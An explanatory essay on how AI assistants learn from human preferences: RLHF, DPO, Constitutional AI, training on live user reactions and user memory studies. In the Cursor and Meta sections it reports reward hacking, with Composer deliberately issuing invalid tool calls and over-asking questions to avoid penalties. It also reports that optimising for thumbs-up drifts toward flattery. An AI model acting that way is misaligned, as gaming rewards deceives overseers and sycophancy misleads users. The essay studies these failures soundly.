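Researchers must also make an assumption about what raters judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. If raters add up the rewards within each clip, as the standard method assumes, they should prefer the first, because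 the car hasn't hit anything yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. In a simple grid-world task, this assumption predicted people's choices better than the standard one and led to better policies.

The two assumptions give the same predictions when both options start from the same place and run to the end of the task, with no chance events. Comparing two complete answers to one prompt seems to meet these conditions, except that an email has consequences after the woman sends it. A rater who looks only at the text may not consider that a quick reply tonight will lead her manager to expect another tomorrow.

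The Bradley–Terry formula is still useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation that makes comparisons usable for training without requiring values to be single numbers. The choice of pairs also affects what the reward model learns. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn when to refuse and how to format an answer, but little about the subtler aspects of truthfulness.

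### Training against the scores

Once the reward model is ready, the assistant answers prompts. The reward model, rather than a person, scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this stage.

Left alone, this process would push the assistant towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including strange answers unlike any that the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

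$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the assistant's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the assistant favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Papers usually call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the reliability of a person's choices. The penalty helps keep the assistant among answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves some variety in those answers.

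The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results. Suppose the two email drafts are the only possible answers and their rewards differ by $\ln 3$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Chance of draft A if the starting model gave it 50% | Chance of draft A if the starting model gave it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
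| 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the assistant started out equally likely to write each draft, then with a penalty of 1 it would write each one as often as raters chose it. With a penalty of 0.1, it would almost never write the draft that a quarter of them preferred. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows that the assistant's final behaviour depends on the penalty engineers choose as well as on the raters' votes.

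Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But Ouyang and colleagues had asked raters to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. With different instructions, the same raters would have trained the reward model to favour different answers.

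### Dropping the separate reward model

RLHF requires developers to train a reward model and then repeatedly sample answers from the assistant to score them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without either step. They started from the exact solution above and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy that would be best for it:

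$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$, which rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, is very expensive to calculate because it involves every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. When the two rewards go into the Bradley–Terry formula, only their difference counts and $Z(x)$ cancels out. That leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the assistant:

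$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an assistant on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. It makes larger changes for pairs that the assistant currently ranks the wrong way round. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding short dialogues.

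DPO is simpler to implement, but it still assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so its implicit reward omits the same things as an explicit one. It also typically learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas a separate reward model can score new answers as the assistant changes.

### Replacing the rater

An AI model can also make the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human raters with an AI model for judgments about harm, and guided it with about ten written principles. Their employer, Anthropic, had found that its human raters rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and that its assistant had learned to be evasive.

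In the first stage, a model answered prompts that people had designed to elicit harmful replies. It then criticised its answer using a principle, rewrote it, and often repeated this with another principle. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the second stage, the new model produced pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and used it to train the assistant. Human evaluators preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned about harm from human labels.

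Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of human labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. Developers can also change a principle without hiring raters again. But people still have to choose the principles, and Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way. The AI model's labels also depend on how it interprets each principle, which readers can't see from the list.

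### The place of human comparisons today

Human raters now have a smaller role than in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", the work that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Preference training, whether by RLHF or DPO, now mainly shapes style and other subtle qualities that are hard to measure. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the result, so no reward model is needed.

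The published recipes that Lambert describes show how the balance has changed:

| Model | Example answers | Comparisons | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 prompts | 33,000 prompts with ranked answers | None |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million, mostly synthetic | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 reasoning samples, then about 800,000 mixed examples | Preference reward models in the final stage | Large-scale training on reasoning problems |

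The number of comparisons grew between the first two recipes, but comparisons no longer necessarily come from human raters. Lambert describes a general shift from human to synthetic data, and the datasets that Arora and colleagues studied also mix human and AI judgments. Developers also have AI graders score answers against *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for one particular prompt, often with a weight for each criterion. This extends reinforcement learning to long reports and other work that has no single correct answer.

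Newer training methods rely even more on reinforcement learning. Several developers now train separate specialist models in areas such as coding, then teach a final model to combine their skills. The Chinese company Moonshot used nine specialists for Kimi K3. Nvidia used more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, as did DeepSeek for DeepSeek V4.

These figures come mostly from companies that release their models' weights. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude haven't published their full training methods, so the amount of human judgment used to train the most widely used assistants is uncertain. The likely split between automated checks and preference judgments is clearer. A program can check whether an assistant booked a meeting at the right time, but not whether its message to the woman's manager was too curt. To assess the message's tone, developers still need a preference judgment from a person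 or from an AI model used in a person's place.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, applied noisy rationality to many kinds of behaviour besides demonstrations and comparisons. They treat each one as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

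A reward function scores a machine's behaviour, so it can't directly score a sentence or a button press. The new element, the *grounding function* $\psi$, translates each option into behaviour that the reward function can score.

| What the person does | What else the person could have done | What the learner compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two outputs | Picked the other output | The two outputs |
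| Demonstrates a task | Done the task in any other way | The demonstration and every alternative |
| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Pushed it in another direction or by another amount | The paths that would follow from each push |
| Gives a thumbs-down | Given a thumbs-up | What the machine did and what the person expected |
| Switches the machine off | Let it continue | Stopping at that point and finishing the task |

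Suppose a woman asks her assistant to send twenty meeting invitations and stops it after three. Her action is an instruction to stop, but the assistant can also interpret it as a choice between two options, which is evidence that she prefers stopping after three invitations to sending all twenty. The assistant can use that evidence the next time she asks for something similar.

The shared formula also lets a machine combine different kinds of evidence and decide which to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the machine knew little. Comparisons became more useful later, for refining what it had learned. A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give can also be informative. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks the problem is serious.

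To get these benefits, the designer has to tell the machine which options the person was choosing from, and outside a formal comparison nobody writes those down. If the woman doesn't know that she can edit the invitations, then stopping the assistant was her only way to object, and it is weaker evidence of how bad the invitations were. *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studies this mismatch between the options a person considers and those the machine assumes.

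The machine also needs the right grounding function and a realistic value of $\beta$, and the person's choice has to depend on the reward. If the woman stopped the assistant because her train had arrived, the interruption would still count, under the formula, as evidence against the remaining seventeen invitations.

Finally, the simplest way to combine different kinds of evidence is to treat each action as independent, as the calculation for the late replies did. If the woman stops the assistant, deletes the drafts and gives a thumbs-down, all because of one misspelled name, the assistant will count that error three times. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

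## Training on everyday use

A user who asks an assistant to draft a message to her manager knows what she wants from it, which a paid rater would have to guess. She also reacts to the draft without being paid. Users of a popular assistant produce millions of such reactions, but these are unlabeled, so developers need a way to turn them into a training signal. In 2026, a university group and two companies described how they do this.

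### Learning from the next message

A language model can often fix its answer after a user complains, but it doesn't retain what it learned once the conversation ends. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to train what it learned into the model's weights. The method needs only the conversation so far ($x$), the answer ($y$) and the user's next message ($o$).

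The model reads the same answer twice. The first time, it has the conversation as it stood when the answer began. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, with a note that this is a future message to use as a guide. The model writes nothing new on either reading. It only calculates how probable it finds each token of the answer, and the change in that probability becomes the training signal:

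$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

Training reinforces tokens that become more probable when the model is given the user's reaction (positive $A_i$) and suppresses tokens that become less probable.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the probability the model gives the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.05 once it reads the complaint. The signal for the comma is $\ln(0.05/0.6)$, or about −2.5. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its signal is about +0.13. Training therefore barely changes the correct part of the answer and discourages the model from continuing after it. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would not have distinguished the correct part from the extra words.

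The signal also tends to vanish when the user's next message is unrelated to the answer. After the assistant drafted a friendly work email, the user's request to make it formal produced strongly negative values for words such as "Hey" and "Quick". When the user instead asked for 27 times 4, the values were close to zero throughout.

The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a subset of about 20,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for containing corrections, complaints or requests for revision. They removed about 6,000 that had no second message from the user, which left 14,000 conversations with roughly 50,000 user reactions. They trained four small models on this data. The table shows the results for two of them, from Alibaba's Qwen family, and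 for a further training run on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat.

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
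| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Of the four models trained on the selected conversations, only the smaller Qwen model declined by more than 0.1 points, and only in mathematics and coding. The other two models improved by smaller amounts. The gains came from what people wrote back, not from copying the answers in the data. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model directly on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

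Most of the improvements are modest, and AI judges produced the AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores, so the table doesn't show whether the people who wrote the complaints would have been happier. The method also learns nothing from users who leave after one answer, satisfied or not.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do offer a theoretical link to what users want, under two assumptions that they call idealised. The first is noisy rationality, applied to the next message. People start from the messages they might send anyway, and favour those that bring them more reward:

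$$P(o \mid x, y) = \frac{q(o \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y, o)}}{Z(x, y)}$$

Here $q$ is the chance of each message regardless of the answer, and $Z(x, y)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The second assumption is that the model uses the message as Bayes' rule would prescribe: it multiplies the original probability of each answer by the chance that this answer would prompt the message, then rescales the results. Averaged over the messages a user might send, the signal for a whole answer is then

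$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the user's average reward for the answer. Unlike the similar term in direct preference optimisation, $Z(x,y)$ depends on the answer as well as the prompt, so a larger signal doesn't guarantee a larger reward even if both assumptions hold.

People easily break the first assumption. If the woman is tired and types "fine, thanks" under a poor draft, she isn't choosing her words to get a particular result. A user can also exploit the method by repeatedly rewarding answers that break the developer's rules, since nothing in the formula separates a fair correction from a manipulative one. This matters because the model can adapt quickly. In an experiment with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, an AI judge preferred the trained model to its starting version more than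 85% of the time after 50 interactions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

The company behind the programming tool Cursor uses live sessions to train Composer, its model that edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding sessions, which can reproduce the computer accurately but not the person giving the instructions.

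In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and, if it has not become noticeably worse at anything, replaces the old one with it. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps because reactions to an old version are a poor guide to the mistakes of a new one. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

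Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. For Composer 1.5, the edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates or margins of error. The two measures of quality are also indirect, since an edit can stay because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely. Still, both improved, and a programmer whose code stops working has a strong reason to remove the edit that broke it.

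Composer also learned to exploit how Cursor calculated rewards. To read a file or run a command, Composer must issue a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

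In the other exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Some of these questions would have been useful, since programmers' requests are often ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

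Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each exploit becomes "a bug report" that the company can use to improve its training.

The two exploits support only part of this argument. Both may well have annoyed users, but that did not correct the model, because Cursor had thrown away the relevant examples in one case and penalized questions too little in the other. Cursor discovered the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and its engineers had to fix the reward themselves. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want, which it did not in either case.

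Monitoring has also caught exploits in simulated training. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a later version that trained in simulated sessions began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the command line. The team spotted these habits during training and added rewards to discourage them. Cursor also reports that Composer 2.5 found increasingly elaborate ways around its artificial training tasks. Live use adds other measurements, such as whether people keep the code. These can expose a cheat if users notice it and someone at the company thinks to look for it, but they help much less with a security hole in a program that appears to work.

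### Why Meta did not optimise for thumbs-up

Meta had far more casual reactions to work with. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight afterwards. It aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much active users did with them. In week-long trials, seven of the eight released versions improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity of use and 19.4% in how much active users did.

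Engagement is a weaker sign of a user's values or welfare than a programmer's decision to keep an edit. Someone can spend an hour with an AI character because she enjoys it or because she can't sleep. Engagement is a relatively simple target, but Meta still found most user reactions too unreliable to train on directly.

The researchers tried five signals: whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, gave a heart, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down, or sent written feedback. For most of these signals, they trained a classifier to predict, from the conversation and the latest answer, whether the reaction would occur. In principle, reinforcement learning could then favour answers with a high predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

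One obstacle was the timing of user feedback. Users tended not to react to a clarifying question early in a conversation, but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. The classifier credited only the final answer, not the question that had made it possible, so it learned to score long answers above questions. Composer's reward had led to the opposite problem, too many questions, which suggests that the results depend heavily on when a system collects its evidence.

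Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A model that optimised the prediction would learn to flatter. Nie and colleagues compare this problem with the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

The remaining problems came from the conversation around the answer. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a classifier could make good predictions by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who has been cheerful for ten minutes will probably stay cheerful after a mediocre reply, and the classifier will wrongly credit the reply for that mood.

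Version 12 of Meta's model had also over-optimized an estimated reward. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50 to 65%. A second reward model, trained on data from internal testing, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, the first engagement measure barely changed and the second fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also jumped. Afterwards, Meta treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model was exploiting errors in the reward model.

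So the company took its main reward from trained annotators, who compared answers as described in the previous section. It kept only two of the user signals, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the conversation would continue. It used these to help rank several candidate answers to the same message, and the best candidates became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Because the chatbot only copied selected answers, it had less opportunity to learn whatever would raise the predictions.

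A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was right about only 50 to 51% of the comparisons that annotators collected from live chats over the next three months, which is no better than guessing. Meta had to keep collecting new judgments, which may be part of the reason its later versions worked.

Cursor and Meta reached different conclusions about training on live reactions, probably in part because the reactions were of different kinds. Programmers have to work with the code they keep, so keeping it is some evidence that they find it useful. A thumbs-up takes almost no effort, most people never give one, and those who do may be using it to say goodbye rather than to rate the response.

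### When users thank an assistant that failed

Politeness creates a similar problem for a system that learns from what people write. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when a small model keeps learning from its own work for weeks or months. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good, and the judge varied between experiments.

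Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. A model with 0.6 billion parameters started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When its attempts were judged by their true outcome, its score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed near that level, in one run for a whole year. When the model judged its own attempts after hearing the user's reaction, its score reached an average of 52 around the sixth day, then fell to 15 by the fourteenth day and 5 by the end of the year. Changing how the model stored its nightly lessons did not prevent the decline.

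Kongsilp then used a separate, fixed model to judge the users' reactions. On the first night of one version, a simulated shopper asked for loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper left with the reply "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this reaction the highest possible score, so the model trained on a failure as though it were a success. In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three such farewells on the first night, and its score fell to 3 or less and never recovered.

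An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. On recorded conversations, this cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that it mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five new runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model got about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four runs had dropped to between 9 and 22. Nearly all their lessons were correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined. The improved judge had also learned from an example almost identical to the shopper's farewell, so recognising such farewells was not an independent test of it.

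Simulated customer service posed a harder problem. The customers saw the conversation but not the database the agent was changing, so they sincerely thanked it for bookings it had got wrong. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After training on the judge's verdicts, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, apparently because about three-quarters of the training data came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the others.

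These were very small models with simulated users, and much of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. A company that pools reactions from millions of people would not ruin its model by misreading three farewells. But scale does not solve the customer-service problem. If the woman thanks her assistant for moving a meeting without knowing that it invited the wrong person, her thanks are evidence only that the reply looked right. Thanks from a million equally uninformed users would only make the system more confident that such replies are correct.

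### What providers may train on

Companies' terms determine whose reactions can enter training. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out.

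OpenAI may train on what individuals share with ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). Depending on a user's settings, this may include prompts, answers, images and files. Opting out keeps new conversations out of training. Temporary Chats are not used for training, and they don't add to the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or from developers who build on its models unless the customer agrees.

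Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations with Claude only if users opted in. In 2025 it began using them unless users opt out, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data in de-identified form for up to five years, under the policy in its *How long do you store my data?*. It doesn't train on Incognito chats. Deleting a chat or opting out keeps the chat out of future training, but does not remove it from training runs in progress or models already trained on it.

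Anthropic lists feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a ground for training on a consumer's chats, separate from the general setting. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its safeguards. By default, it does not train on data from its commercial products, but according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a customer who sends feedback through those buttons may make the chat available for training.

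These terms set out what data the companies may use, but they explain little about how a complaint or a rating becomes a reward. They also affect which conversations are used for training. If the woman drafts her messages to her manager through her employer's business account, her corrections normally aren't used to train the model, but if she gets help with the same messages at home, on a personal account with the default settings, her corrections may affect how the model writes for everyone.

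## Building a picture of one user

Training on users' reactions changes the model a little for everyone. To adapt to one user, an assistant can instead rely on user memory, its stored notes about that person. The system writes and stores notes, searches them when the user next asks for something, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before answering.

### From a remark to a note

Suppose the woman pastes in a draft and writes, "Make this shorter, I want to send it to my manager before bed." The assistant shortens it, decides it has learned something useful for later, and saves the note "User prefers short emails". Three weeks later she asks for a letter disputing a charge from her landlord. The system searches its notes, finds one about writing, and places it above her request. The model then produces four polite lines without the dates and amounts she needs.

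The assistant recorded its inference in the note instead of her words. She had asked for one shorter email on one evening, but the assistant left out the evening and the manager, and only the note is available in the later steps.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT takes such notes. Eighty regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. In 65 of the histories, the researchers found 2,050 memory entries and traced each to the message that prompted it.

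84 of those messages, or 4%, asked ChatGPT to remember, change or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without being asked. The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently.

About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as what the person wanted, felt or believed. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. One entry described a user's fear of failure in career decisions. About 7% of all entries contained specially protected data, most often about health, although under OpenAI's policy ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. An AI model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 74% on the legal ones.

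An AI judge then checked whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some ratings were low because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. In one weakly supported case, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user could have been making a playlist for a friend.

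Most entries therefore reflected the conversation accurately. But even an accurate record of what someone said once can be a poor guide to what they want another time.

### Watching someone work

Conversations contain only what people choose to tell the assistant. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from anything on a person's screen. This *general user model* turns screenshots, emails and notifications into short statements about the person. Each statement has a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.

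In the paper's running example, the system sees someone open dessert recipes between paragraphs and proposes "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. Later it sees the person send such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It retrieves the earlier statement, and a language model merges the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The original statements described what was on the screen, but "distracted" is a judgment about what the person should have been doing. The system added this judgment in the same step that raised its confidence score to the maximum.

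To test accuracy, 18 people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. A version that couldn't retrieve or revise earlier statements reached 74%, so these steps hardly affected accuracy. They mainly improved the confidence scores, which the researchers measured with the Brier score:

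$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the system's confidence in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is correct and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could revise statements but not search for relevant older ones. In a second study, five people let an assistant built on the model observe their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled statements as correct, and the Brier score was 0.28.

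Shaikh and colleagues describe both sets of scores as well calibrated, which seems generous. A system that gave every email statement 76% confidence would have scored about 0.18, and one that gave every screen statement 50% would have scored 0.25. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is at least safer than overconfidence. The accuracy figures also include statements that would fit almost anyone, such as "is aware of the risks associated with investing".

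The system inferred values as well as facts. It concluded from one participant's food-delivery emails that the person valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. From the screens, it inferred that one participant put communicating with an adviser ahead of other people and that another was unhappy at work. Both of these participants marked the statement as correct. But people found it harder to trace such conclusions to the evidence than to trace plain facts about their jobs. For example, someone who orders dinner every night may value convenience or may have a broken oven. The system once inferred, wrongly but with fairly high confidence, that the contents of a phishing email reflected the recipient's interests.

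Correct inferences could be very useful. The system had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so it offered a few ideas for his honeymoon and left the itinerary to him. Participants rated a quarter of the system's suggestions as strong or excellent.

Talebirad, Jime and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, focus on who controls the watching. In *cooperative observation*, the user chooses which sources the system can see, judges the help it gives, and then opens, narrows or closes those sources. They express the limits of any such system as

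$$I(S; A) \le I(S; H)$$

where $S$ is the current state of the user's life, $H$ is everything the system has observed, $A$ is what it does, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A better model can make better use of the history, but it can't add facts about the user that the history doesn't contain. If the woman's fear of her manager leaves no trace in her mail or calendar, the assistant can guess at it from general knowledge of offices, but it has no evidence that she is afraid.

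The framework also separates a user's immediate approval from her later judgment of whether the help did her good. More access counts as cooperative only if it improves that later judgment. The framework is still a proposal, tried so far by one of the researchers, who used a prototype called Organizm for six months, writing 127 daily logs and gradually adding a calendar, deadlines and finances. Talebirad and colleagues report no accuracy figures and say that a record of one user can't establish whether the approach works.

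### When a preference should not apply

Even a correct note about a user's preference can lead to a bad answer. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same question, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In one situation she has the bowl to herself, and in the other she is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

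Eight models received the preference among 16 notes, with an instruction to use memories when relevant. In one test they chose from four prepared replies, and in the other they wrote their own. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Both situations right, choosing a reply | Both situations right, writing a reply | Preference used in both situations, writing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
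| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two tests used different scoring rules, so the first two columns aren't directly comparable. As the last column shows, the models usually failed by applying the preference regardless of the situation. A stricter instruction, which distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied, raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing replies to only 26.8%. Better searching wouldn't solve the problem either. A relevance filter marked the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs, because spicy food is relevant to a noodle order whoever is eating.

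Some of the failures are debatable. One user "drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee" but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee elsewhere later, and the AI judge counted this as wrong. A person who really drinks only that kind of coffee might agree with Claude. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for eating alone and another for eating with others, although many users would find them helpful.

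The noodle example shows how a remembered preference falls short of a value. The note records that the user likes very hot food, but not how much she cares about it compared with a friend's comfort. People usually settle such conflicts without thinking, because they know why they want something and what else they care about. The models had only a note about one desire, and they tended to follow it regardless of the situation.

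A preference about style can have more serious effects. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each scenario included facts about the user that created a risk, a question that didn't mention the risk, and two or three critical points a good answer should contain. Cahyono then added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory.

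This line made every model leave out critical points more often. The share of answers missing at least one rose from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Short answers can still include safety advice. A user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini replied in 23 words but still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. When the stored preference also ruled out warnings, Gemini left out the distance and answered only, "Under an eave or awning."

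The wish for brevity also affected how the models handled choices that depended on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, even though a user who wants shorter answers hasn't asked the assistant to decide for her. The models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 3% to 38% of answers with the brevity note, but almost never with neutral memory.

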